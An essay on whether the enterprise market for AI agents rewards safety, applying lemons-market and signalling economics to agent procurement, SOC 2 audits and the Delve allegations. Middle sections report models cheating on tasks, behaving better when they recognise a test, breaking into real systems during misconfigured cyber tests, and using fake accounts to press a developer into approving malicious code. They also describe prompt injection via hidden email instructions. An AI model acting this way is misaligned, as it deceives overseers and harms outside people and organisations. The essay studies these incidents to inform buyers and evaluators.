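# Does the structure of the enterprise software market reward or punish safety in AI agents?

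## What companies buy when they buy an AI agent, and what safety means there

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in a company's systems, such as sending mail or changing a customer's record, rather than only answering questions. Companies use agents to sort support requests, prepare sales meetings, do research and write code. The *AI Agents Buyers Guide* (2026), from the research and advisory firm ISG, compares 32 vendors, most of which sold other business software before they sold agents. Because agents can act, they can also do damage, such as paying the wrong person or sending a confidential file to a stranger who tricks them. Safety here means how rarely an agent causes harm, whether because it is attacked, makes a mistake or pursues aims its users did not set. Vendors can usually make an agent safer by spending more on it, but whether they have a commercial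 reason to do so depends on how companies buy agents.

### Three routes to an agent

Many companies get their agents inside a suite, a set of business programs that one vendor sells under one licence. The best-known is Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and whose assistant and agents are called Copilot. Google has a rival suite, Workspace. Salesforce, which makes software for keeping customer records, sells Agentforce, and ServiceNow sells agents alongside its software for routing requests to IT and personnel departments. Most of these vendors' buyers already use their software, which makes the vendors incumbents. In *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, Goldman (2026) describes Salesforce and Microsoft as betting that customers want agents embedded where their data already sits. Buyers seem to lean that way. In *Leaders, gainers and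 unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, 65% of enterprises preferred an incumbent's product when there was one.

A company can also buy agents from the firms that develop the models. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which lets its model Claude carry out tasks in common business programs. OpenAI launched Frontier a month later as a platform on which agents work across a customer's databases, personnel software and ticketing tools, whoever made them. State Farm and Uber were among Frontier's first customers. But Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, points out that large enterprises often buy access to models through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the bill may still come from an incumbent.

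The remaining sellers, such as Kore.ai and n8n, are specialists, many of them start-ups, that make agents for one job or industry, or tools for building agents. Their selling point is speed. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, reporting on the a16z survey, notes that larger companies value the faster innovation of firms that began with AI. No seller has a stable lead. In VentureBeat's monthly surveys, respondents most often named Microsoft's platform as their main one in spring 2026, Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August, although the sample also changed.

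The company that sells an agent may not have made the model it runs on. Microsoft at first built Copilot entirely on OpenAI's models. In March 2026 it announced Copilot Cowork, an agent for long tasks, which runs on Claude. According to Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, it also uses the same "agentic harness" as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, meaning the code that lets the model use other programs and keeps it within guardrails. Microsoft's version ran in the customer's section of Microsoft's cloud, under the data protection the customer already had, while Anthropic's ran on the employee's computer. Two agents with the same model and harness can therefore differ in safety, because they can reach different files and are subject to different controls.

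A company that uses Claude through Microsoft's Copilot also contracts with Microsoft alone. Microsoft's documentation lists Anthropic as a subprocessor, a subcontractor that handles customers' data, and applies Microsoft's own terms to this use of Claude. Customers could once accept Anthropic's separate terms instead, but Microsoft ended that option on 1 May 2026. The company may not know which model it is using, either. By November 2026, a Copilot feature called Auto was choosing the model for each task to balance "quality, speed, and cost" (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*), though employees could also choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model if company policy allowed. That list omits safety, which may only mean that Microsoft screens the models beforehand. Still, a buyer that tested Copilot in spring could be running a different model by autumn.

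Companies with many agents need a way to keep track of them, and vendors now sell agent control planes, which register a company's agents, set their permissions and record what they do. Microsoft has sold one, Agent 365, since May 2026. OpenAI built similar functions into Frontier, which gives each agent a defined identity and explicit permissions (Axios, *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) reported in November that customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 in its first half-year. It was also extending the product to agents from Salesforce, ServiceNow, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a company can buy an agent from one firm and supervise it with a competitor's product. Employees also use agents that nobody in security or procurement has chosen. Microsoft (2026) warned in May that employees were installing agents such as OpenClaw and Claude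 Code on their own machines, where many run outside the company's controls.

### One purchase, from wish to renewal

Suppose an insurer's claims department wants an agent to read incoming claims, look up the policy, update the record and write to the customer. The head of claims has a backlog and a budget, and cares mainly about how many claims the agent can clear.

The head of claims draws up a short list of vendors with help from the IT department, keeping it short because assessing vendors is expensive. Fidji Simo of OpenAI recalled that when she ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart, it had to assess hundreds of software vendors and then spend months integrating each one it picked. She was launching a product that promised to end this, but the complaint is common, and the expense favours sellers the insurer already knows. The insurer then runs a trial, ideally on its own claims.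 A few weeks of testing will reveal everyday mistakes, but much less about how the agent behaves under attack unless someone deliberately attacks it.

Then the security team reviews the agent, asking what it can read and change, whether strangers can send it text, what it logs, and whose authority it acts under. Some agents have delegated access, which means they act on behalf of an employee, while others have their own credentials and permissions. The claims agent would probably have its own, and it would read letters from strangers all day, so a careful reviewer might not let it pay out money. The reviewer can also reject the agent altogether.

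Lawyers and privacy officers can also veto a purchase, and they want to know where the data goes. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, warned that using Claude in Copilot sent data to Anthropic's data centres, mainly in the United States, which some regulated or multinational customers could not accept. The procurement department comes last. It negotiates price, contract length and who pays if something goes wrong, and it can stall a deal if it dislikes the terms.

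How well this sequence suits agents is debatable. a16z reported in 2025 that buying AI had come to resemble buying any other software, with more rigorous evaluation. *Strategic Focus*, a report by Milligan and Sayers for the research firm Verdantix, finds some of the usual procurement processes insufficient for agents and says vendors' claims often exceed proven outcomes. It advises buyers to examine integration, technical robustness, governance and risk controls, cost, and long-term service. It doesn't list safety separately, though robustness and risk controls cover parts of it. ISG's guide groups safety with governance and compliance. That guide is a weak tool for a cautious buyer anyway, because the copy Oracle licensed, which ranks Oracle first, gives the product's capabilities 40% of the score on one page and 55% on another.

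Whether the insurer can change its mind after signing depends on the contract. Herrera and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, citing the company's stock-market prospectus, that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been steering large customers towards multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending, in return for lower rates. As more of them sign, fewer can respond to a bad incident by leaving. At renewal the insurer can, in principle, act on a year's experience of the agent, but by then its claims staff have built their work around it, which makes switching harder.

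Buying through a suite skips much of this. The insurer approved Microsoft years ago and has a contract in force, so a new agent can arrive as a new feature. In January 2026 Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers outside the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom. Only a global administrator, the role with the highest level of control over a company's Microsoft account, could switch it off. An outside start-up's agent needs approval from several people before the company can use it, whereas Claude stayed on unless an administrator noticed and switched it off.

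The people who can veto a purchase only partly overlap with the people who bear the consequences of a mistake. The security team takes the blame if the claims agent leaks files but gets none of the time the agent saves, so it has a reason for caution that the claims department lacks. The insurer pays for the investigation and repair, while its customers suffer any harm from the exposure of their medical details. The vendor may lose the renewal, but otherwise it pays only what the contract or a court requires.

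### Four kinds of safety

Whether a buyer has a selfish reason to care about safety depends on which kind is at stake.

Resistance to attack is the kind of safety that security teams know best. An attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Spataro, a Microsoft executive, compared this to phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, because an agent with an email address can also receive and respond to them. When this defence fails, the buyer usually suffers stolen data, stolen money or days of interrupted work. Other people bear part of the loss, because much of the data in a company's systems is about them.

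Reliability means doing the task correctly when nobody is interfering. An agent that misreads a policy and overpays a claim costs the insurer money directly, and someone will probably find the error in the accounts. Unsurprisingly, buyers in a survey discussed by Fortune (2026) had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance. But if the agent misreads the policy and underpays, the claimant loses money and the insurer gains, at least until someone complains.

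An agent stays within its permissions when it reads and changes only what the company meant it to. It can fail to do so in two ways. The company may have granted too much access, so that an agent with an employee's full permissions finds a salary list that the employee could always have opened but never looked for. Or the agent may get around a limit to finish its task, acting on an aim that no user set. Microsoft's warning about agents lists oversharing of data and actions with excessive privileges. These failures harm the buyer, who often doesn't notice because a file looks the same after the wrong colleague has read it.

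An agent can harm outsiders who had no part in buying it, such as a claimant it wrongly turns down, a stranger whose details it publishes, or another company whose systems it disrupts. This harm affects the buyer only if it leads to a lawsuit, regulatory action or bad publicity. Economists call it an externality, and better-informed buyers would not remove it, because a buyer who sees the danger may still have no reason to pay to avoid it. The four kinds overlap in practice. One malicious email can lead an agent to exceed its permissions and cause a leak that hurts thousands of outsiders.

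### What would count as a reward

A market can reward a safer agent with a higher price, more sales at the same price, or a place on the shortlist. At the insurer, procurement would have to approve a higher price, but its job is to keep prices down. Sales volume depends on departments like claims, which look first at what the agent gets done. The shortlist is largely up to the security team, which rejects agents that fall below a minimum standard but gives no extra credit for exceeding it. If a place on the shortlist were the only reward, the market could exclude the worst agents without giving vendors a reason to build agents much safer than the standard requires.

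A market that ignores safety is also different from one that punishes it. Suppose a vendor sells an agent for $30 per user per month and could spend another $2 to make it safer, by testing it longer and having it ask a person before it moves money. If just as many buyers keep paying $30, the market ignores safety and the vendor loses $2. If buyers notice only that the new version interrupts them more, and some leave or demand a discount, the market punishes safety and the vendor loses more than $2. A vendor interested only in profit makes the change only if it brings in more than it costs. Vendors can keep up safety work that the market ignores if it is cheap or they want it for other reasons, but this is much harder when the market punishes it. A market that ignores safety may start to punish it if buyers cannot tell which products are safer, since they will pay only for average quality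 and the makers of better, costlier products may withdraw. Economists call this a lemons market. The risk is real for agents, because buyers often have little safety information to go on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, 13 of them enterprise platforms, found significant gaps in what developers disclose about safety.

One of two rival views of this market is that large suites make agents safer. Their vendors already run the systems that identify users, limit access and log activity, and can extend them to agents. A customer with one supplier also has fewer connections between products where things can go wrong. And a vendor that sells a company nearly all its software has a great deal to lose from one disastrous agent. Customers appear to want this consolidation, at least according to Microsoft, which said they had asked for fewer tools (Mitchell 2026, *Microsoft unveils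 Agent 365 & new Microsoft 365 E7 suite*).

On the other view, suites protect unsafe agents from competition. When an agent comes with software the company must have anyway, the company doesn't compare it with other agents, so a safer rival has no chance to show that it is safer. The incumbent keeps the sale even if its agent is mediocre, and a customer that regrets the choice would have to separate its mail, files and records from the suite to leave. The first view mostly concerns what a suite vendor can do for safety and the second what it has to do, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

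## When buyers cannot see how safe an agent is

Whichever view of suites is right, buyers can reward a vendor for a safer agent only if they can tell it is safer. If agents came with a safety label as easy to read as the price, a safer agent would at least have a better chance of making the insurer's shortlist. No such label exists, so the market for agents could become a lemons market.

### What a buyer can judge, and when

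Phillip Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, sorted goods by when a buyer can judge them. A dress is a search good because shoppers can judge its style before they pay, while tinned tuna is an experience good because they have to eat it to learn how it tastes. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added qualities that buyers often cannot judge even after using the product. A patient feels the same after an appendix is removed whether it was diseased or healthy, and so never learns whether the operation was necessary. Economists call goods with such qualities credence goods, because buyers have to take them on trust.

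An agent has qualities of every type. Before signing, the insurer can inspect the claims agent's price, the systems it connects to and the permissions it asks for. The insurer can learn how often the agent misreads a policy only by using it. Reliability is therefore mostly an experience good, though even with use the insurer may not discover mistakes that nobody has a reason to report, or mistakes so rare that months pass without one.

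Resistance to attack is closer to a credence good. If a year passes without a known break-in, the agent may have good defences, or nobody may have attacked it, or a thief may have copied the files and left no trace. A successful attack reveals the weakness if somebody notices it, but only after the damage is done. Buyers can only partly check whether an agent stays within its permissions. The settings show what the company has allowed, but somebody has to read the logs to find out what the agent did. Harm to outsiders is the hardest for the buyer to see. A claimant whom the agent wrongly rejects gets the same letter as one it rightly rejects, so even the victim may not know, and the insurer has little reason to find out.

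### How good products disappear

George Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* why hidden quality can do more damage than a few disappointed customers. His main example was used cars, where the owner knows whether the car is a bad one (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't. His argument has five premises:

1. Products differ in quality, and sellers need a higher price to part with good ones.
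2. Sellers know the quality of what they sell.
3. Buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones before paying, though they know roughly how common each is.
4. Buyers therefore offer one price for all of them, based on average quality.
5. Sellers who would lose money at that price leave the market.

When the sellers of good products leave, average quality falls, so buyers offer lower prices and more sellers may leave. This can happen even if everyone is honest and sensible.

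Suppose a careful vendor of agents spends $100 a year per user, while a careless vendor spends $50. Buyers would value the agent at $130 per user if they knew the vendor was careful and $60 if they knew it was careless. If half the vendors are careful and buyers cannot tell which, they offer the average value, 0.5 × $130 + 0.5 × $60 = $95. Careful vendors would lose $5 per user at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers then offer $60, which the careless vendors accept. A careful vendor's agent would have created $30 more value per user than it cost, compared with $10 for a careless vendor's. The market has therefore lost the more valuable product, even though buyers would have paid for it if they could have recognized it.

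The result depends on the share of vendors that are careful, q. Buyers offer 130q + 60(1 − q), or 60 + 70q dollars, which covers the careful vendors' $100 only when q is at least 4/7, about 57%. This assumes that buyers offer the full amount a seat is worth to them. If they bargain for a discount, careful vendors need a larger share to survive.

In Akerlof's own example, with cars of every grade, the market collapses. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner will sell a car of quality x for x thousand dollars, and a buyer would pay 1.5x thousand for it. At a price of p thousand dollars, for any p up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality below p. The average quality of those cars is p/2, so a buyer will pay at most 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p thousand, which is less than the price. At prices above $2,000, every car is for sale, but the average quality is only 1, so a buyer will pay at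 most $1,500. Nobody trades, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

The problem is worse in software than in used cars because a software vendor chooses how careful to be, whereas a car is good or bad before its owner decides to sell it. Suppose 70% of vendors are careful, so buyers offer $109 a seat. A careful vendor earns $9 a seat and a careless one $59. Any careful vendor could earn another $50 a seat by spending less on safety, and its price would hardly change as long as buyers could not tell. A careful majority is therefore not stable if vendors care only about profit.

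Large vendors also have an advantage because much of the cost of careful software is the same however many copies they sell. A testing programme that costs $5 million a year, for example, adds $50 a seat for a vendor with 100,000 seats but only $5 for one with a million. The large vendor's total cost is then $55 a seat, less than the $60 that buyers offer even when they expect the worst. A suite vendor could therefore afford to be careful in a market that had already driven out every careful start-up, although it would still make $5 million a year more by cancelling the programme. The advantage of size is smaller for some safety measures, such as having a second model check each action, because their cost grows with use.

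### From used cars to software

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the argument to software in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Buyers could not check vendors' claims that their products were secure, so they had no reason to pay extra for security. Anderson gave two other causes of insecure software. In markets where the first product to catch on tends to win, vendors do better by shipping early and fixing flaws later. Attackers also have an easier job than defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find them all. If a program contains a million obscure flaws and an attacker knows one of them, a vendor that fixes 100,000 has only a 10% chance of having fixed that one.

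Bruce Schneier later described the same pattern among firewalls in *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007). He recalled that more than a hundred had once competed, and that the winners were the ones that were easy to set up and didn't annoy their users, rather than the most secure. Anderson and Tyler Moore repeated the lemons argument in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), but added that the vendor often doesn't know how secure its software is either. This fits poorly with the argument, which assumes that sellers know more about quality than buyers do.

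Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, based a rival theory on that ignorance. He argued that a buyer's lack of information doesn't imply that the seller has it. Grigg wrote down what a rational buyer would need to know. If an attack costs C and has probability p, the expected loss is Cp. A product that cuts the cost by a fraction S and the probability by a fraction s is then worth Cp(S + s − sS). For a $1 million loss with a 5% chance, a product that halves both is worth $37,500. The calculation is easy, but nobody knows S or s. A buyer can check that a burglar alarm beeps, but not that it will stop burglars, because they look for gaps the test didn't cover.

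In Grigg's theory, buyers who cannot judge security copy one another, rather than pushing prices down to the value of a poor product as Akerlof's theory predicts. They settle on a standard set of purchases, which Grigg calls silver bullets, that protects them from blame whether or not it protects them from attack. He quotes Anderson's observation that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, to reduce their chance of being fired when things go wrong. This would favour incumbents for reasons unrelated to safety. Grigg concedes that his evidence is anecdotal and that he knew of no study that had tested either theory.

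### Whether the maker knows

Akerlof's first premise, that quality varies, seems to hold for agents. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave models tasks that tempted them to cheat, and found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. The premise that sellers know the quality of what they sell is more doubtful. A vendor surely knows more than any customer about its agent's everyday mistakes, because it can run the agent through thousands of test tasks and hears complaints from all its users. It knows much less about misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims nobody gave it.

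Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low previously. The *System Card* (2026) for its September models attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August rating for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. It also concerned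 catastrophic harm, which is very different from an agent mishandling a claim. Still, Anthropic publishes more about safety than almost any other company, and it could not give its reviewers a confident answer.

A maker can also be slow to learn what its models have already done. In some cybersecurity tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and in four cases it broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, a scale no customer could match, and found nothing else as serious.

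Test results are also less informative when a model can recognise a test, because it may behave well only while it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

It is unclear how often noticing a test changes what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether awareness made those choices better or worse. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt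 began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

The same uncertainty has already led a maker and its outside testers to disagree. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. The Institute ran the exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute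 disagree about whether this was due to better training or the models' awareness of the test.

A suite vendor that buys its model from a developer knows even less. It cannot see how the developer trained the model, and the developer cannot see what permissions each customer grants. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes agents built on HubSpot's business software as a joint product of HubSpot and its customer, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributes. This also makes Akerlof's distinction between buyer and seller less clear, because a customer that grants its own agent too much access makes it unsafe.

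All this supports Grigg, but Akerlof's conclusion still holds. Even a vendor that is unsure how safe its agent is knows how much it has spent on making it safe. In the example of the $100 seat, buyers will still offer $95 and the careful vendor will still lose $5, as long as its spending makes harm less likely and buyers cannot observe that spending.

Vendors also withhold information from outsiders. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Vendors can have legitimate reasons for secrecy. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research rather than safety, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

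Grigg's point matters more for remedies. A seller that knows how safe its agent is can open its files or have an auditor check them, but if nobody knows, the files contain little to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a similar case about the danger of losing control of AI. She argues that companies' claims are too vague to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence. She also complains of a "massive information asymmetry" between AI companies and outside scientists, so she evidently thinks that both kinds of ignorance exist at once.

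### What vendors publish

Vendors publish little of what they do know about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of its 30 agents, including guardrails, safety test results, outside testing and known incidents, as of 31 December 2025. Of the 240 entries, 135 were blank. The 13 enterprise platforms had the largest share of blank entries, at 66% (69 of 104), compared with 60% for agents that work through a web browser and 44% for chat assistants. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and only three agents had documented third-party testing. Nine agents had published capability scores.

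Vendors that do publish safety information may still leave out what buyers need to know. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, so the Index warns that documents covering only the model may give buyers false assurance. Enterprise platforms mostly treated safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for instance, disclosed that a firm had tested its agent product by trying to break into it, but not the firm's methods or findings.

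A blank entry means only that the researchers found nothing public, and the vendor may have done work it did not publish. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% responded, and four supplied substantive comments. A large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement than a university team can find on the web, and vendors may have published more in 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, two of which sell office suites, reported the most, so big companies do not seem especially prone to silence.

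Twenty-five of 30 agents have no published safety results, which is puzzling. If buyers cared about safety and could check vendors' claims, vendors with good results would publish them, and buyers would become suspicious of the rest. Soon only the vendors with the worst results would have a reason not to publish. Something must be preventing this. Some vendors may have run no tests or may dislike the results, while others may fear helping attackers and competitors. The explanation that best fits the buying process is that most customers don't ask for results, because the departments that want an agent look first at how much work it can do.

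### What buyers can find out for themselves

A large company is better equipped to judge an agent than Akerlof's ordinary buyer is to judge a used car. Its security experts can check the agent's permissions, send it emails with hidden instructions, and read its logs if the product keeps detailed ones. These checks work well for excessive access and known methods of attack, but less well for attacks that nobody has invented yet, and the results go out of date when the vendor changes the model. Testing is also expensive because every customer has to repeat much the same tests, and a firm with no security team can't run them at all.

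A pilot shows how an agent performs on the company's own work. It reveals common errors well but can miss rare ones. If the insurer's agent handles 1,000 claims without a serious mistake, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. On 100,000 claims a year, that still allows for up to about 300 serious mistakes. An agent that makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 claims would get through the trial without one about nine times out of ten, so the trial would rarely distinguish it from a far safer agent. If peralice's result holds more widely, an agent that recognises a trial might also behave better during it than afterwards. This should be less of a problem in a pilot on real claims, with nothing to mark it as a test, than in a vendor's benchmark.

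Companies also buy repeatedly, so they can learn how reliable an agent is before they renew, but one customer's experience teaches very little about the risk of serious attacks. Suppose that 2% of a careful vendor's customers suffer a serious incident each year, compared with 6% of a careless vendor's. If a buyer initially thinks a vendor is equally likely to be careful or careless, a year without incident should raise the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 51%. In the earlier example, buyers would pay a careful vendor's costs only if they thought that chance was above 57%, which would take seven years without incident. Until then, whether concern for its reputation makes a vendor careful depends partly on how easily its customers can leave.

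Buyers can solve much of this problem by pooling their experience. If 1,000 customers of each vendor reported every incident, there would be about 20 reports a year for the careful vendor and 60 for the careless one, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best reason to think buyers could escape a lemons market, at least for failures that somebody notices. But a company that admits to a leak risks lawsuits and bad publicity, while others get most of the benefit of its report.

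The incidents that do become public are hard to interpret. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of its 30 agents, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio, ServiceNow's agents and Claude Code. Claude Code was also the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. A popular product that researchers examine closely and whose maker is open about problems can end up with a worse record than an obscure one that nobody has tested. Buyers can't use a list of incidents to compare agents without knowing how many customers each agent has and how hard people have looked for problems.

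None of these methods does much to protect people outside the company. Experts test for threats to their employer, pilots measure the work the employer wants done, and incident reports usually begin with a loss the company has noticed. All three could miss an agent that rejected one valid claim in 200, and the rejections might even appear to save the company money.

### Prices and departures

Akerlof's last two premises, that buyers pay for average quality and that careful sellers leave, fit agents only loosely. An agent sold as a feature of a suite may have no separate price for buyers to mark down. Buyers who don't think about safety won't discount for it, and will pay according to what the agent can do. This also hurts careful vendors, since their extra spending on safety earns them nothing.

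Careful vendors don't seem to be leaving, though, as they would in a pure lemons market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the companies that report most fully on safety, and each was at some point the most common main platform among enterprises in the monthly surveys of 2026. But a company can publish a lot about safety without being safe, and these companies may be winning customers with more capable agents and using the revenue to pay for safety work. A vendor under pressure may also find it easier to cut back on safety than to leave. It can test the next version of its agent for two weeks instead of six, and let it move money without asking a person first. Customers would notice fewer interruptions, but probably nothing else until something went wrong.

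## Certificates, questionnaires, warranties and audits as proof of safety

A careful vendor would have less reason to cut back on safety if it could prove to buyers that it was careful. Vendors offer many kinds of proof, from audit reports to warranties. The credibility of each depends largely on how hard it would be for a careless vendor to offer it.

### What makes a signal believable

An action is an informative signal if it is worthwhile for good sellers to take but not for bad sellers to copy. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition in the 1970s, using the example of job applicants. Employers cannot see who is able, but if able people find it easier to get a degree, the higher wage may make a degree worthwhile only for them. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

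In the earlier example, a careful vendor spends $100 a year per seat and a careless one $50. Buyers would pay $130 for the careful vendor's agent and $60 for the careless one's if they could tell them apart. Suppose they rely on a certificate to tell them apart. A certified careful vendor earns 130 − 100 = $30 a seat before paying for the certificate, so it will apply only if the certificate costs at most that much. A careless vendor earns 60 − 50 = $10 a seat without the certificate and 130 − 50 = $80 with it, a gain of $70. The certificate therefore separates the two only if it costs the careful vendor at most $30 a seat and would cost the careless one more than $70.

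Auditors don't charge careless vendors more than twice as much as careful ones, so something else has to deter careless vendors from applying, usually the risk of failing. Suppose an audit costs every applicant f dollars a seat, and a careful vendor always passes while a careless one passes with probability p. The careless vendor expects to gain 70p − f dollars a seat by applying, so it stays away if p is below f/70. At $10 a seat, the audit works if fewer than one in seven careless applicants would pass. At $30, the most a careful vendor can afford, more than four in seven must still fail. If a vendor can keep a failure secret and go to another auditor, it will keep applying as long as the first attempt was worth making, and will eventually pass.

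The audit fee does little to deter large vendors, which can spread it over many seats, as they can the cost of testing. A $100,000 audit costs $50 a seat for a start-up with 2,000 seats, which even a careful start-up can't afford. For a suite vendor with a million seats, careful or not, it costs ten cents a seat. Buyers could learn something from the audit about a vendor of that size only if the vendor had a real chance of failing or faced a penalty that grew with its number of customers.

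Persuading a careless vendor to reform is harder than keeping a careful one in business. The careless vendor now earns $10. If it raised its spending to $100 a seat and bought the certificate, it would earn $30 minus the certificate's cost, so it would reform only if the certificate cost less than $20.

Now suppose that, for $1 a seat, software can produce all the documents an auditor wants to see, whether or not the vendor does what they describe. A careless vendor spends $1 to gain $70. Soon every vendor has the certificate, so buyers learn nothing from it, and if half the vendors are careful, the price goes back to $95. The careful vendor, which was losing $5 a seat before the certificate existed, now loses $6. Automation also saves honest vendors a lot of tedious work, and it does no harm as long as the auditor checks that the controls exist. The certificate stops being informative when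 automation makes evidence cheap to fake and the auditor accepts that evidence without checking it.

### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

The usual proof of security in business software is a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines a vendor's controls, such as those for limiting access to customer data and responding to incidents, against criteria set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The vendor pays the firm and defines the system it examines. Chio, who runs the start-up Coverbase, complains that procurement teams tend to relax and move on once a vendor hands over the report.

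The report leaves out much of what matters for an agent. It can give the insurer some confidence that the vendor's staff cannot browse its claims files, but it isn't designed to show whether the agent will obey instructions hidden in a claimant's letter or how often it misreads a policy. KPMG, an accounting firm that advises on these reports, expects forthcoming changes to the criteria to cover AI, which may narrow the gap.

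In March 2026, allegations against the start-up Delve raised the question of whether some audit reports showed anything. Delve sold software that helped companies pass SOC 2 and similar audits, and it promised in days what normally takes months. It had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous post, accused the company of producing fake evidence and generating auditors' conclusions for firms that merely rubber-stamped them. The post also alleged that Delve told clients they were fully compliant when they had skipped major requirements.

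IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises allegations that some conclusions existed before the period under audit had ended, and that some reports marked controls as effective although evidence about access reviews, logging or incident response was missing. If these are true, hundreds of companies may have shown customers reports that were not based on real testing.

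Delve denied it. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said it doesn't conduct audits or issue reports, and that its software only collects information and helps customers put the requirements into practice. It said independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions, and that what the post called pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed, but neither settles who was right. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which is hostile to the company, says that 493 of 494 leaked reports were almost identical, down to the same typing error. Auditors reuse a lot of wording, so templates could explain the similarity. The more damaging allegation is that reports included conclusions about how controls had worked over a period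 that wasn't over yet, which templates could not explain.

Even if, as Delve says, its software only gathers evidence and everything depends on the auditor, a buyer such as the insurer needs to know how thorough the auditor was, and a vendor in a hurry has no reason to pick a thorough one. Prices had also become very low. According to ComplianceHub, Delve's price reportedly fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with another security certificate and a test break-in included, and its competitor Vanta sold a SOC 2 package for about $5,000. For a vendor with 10,000 seats, $6,000 is 60 cents a seat, while a careless vendor in the example would gain $70 a seat if buyers took the report as proof of care.

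### Questionnaires and management standards

Many buyers also send vendors a security questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions on topics like encryption and staff training. Both sides pay staff to write or read the answers, but usually nobody verifies them. One advantage over a certificate is that the buyer chooses the questions. The insurer could ask whether the claims agent can ever pay out money without a person's approval, and what happened the last time someone attacked it in a test.

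A false answer is easy to write, but it leaves a record that the insurer could use in a dispute, especially if the contract incorporates the answers. A careless vendor therefore risks more by claiming to be safe than a careful one does, as Spence's condition requires, though the difference is small when customers rarely discover the failure. But a careless vendor seldom needs to lie. For example, a company that tests its agents every quarter and ignores the results can truthfully write, "We regularly test our agents against malicious instructions."

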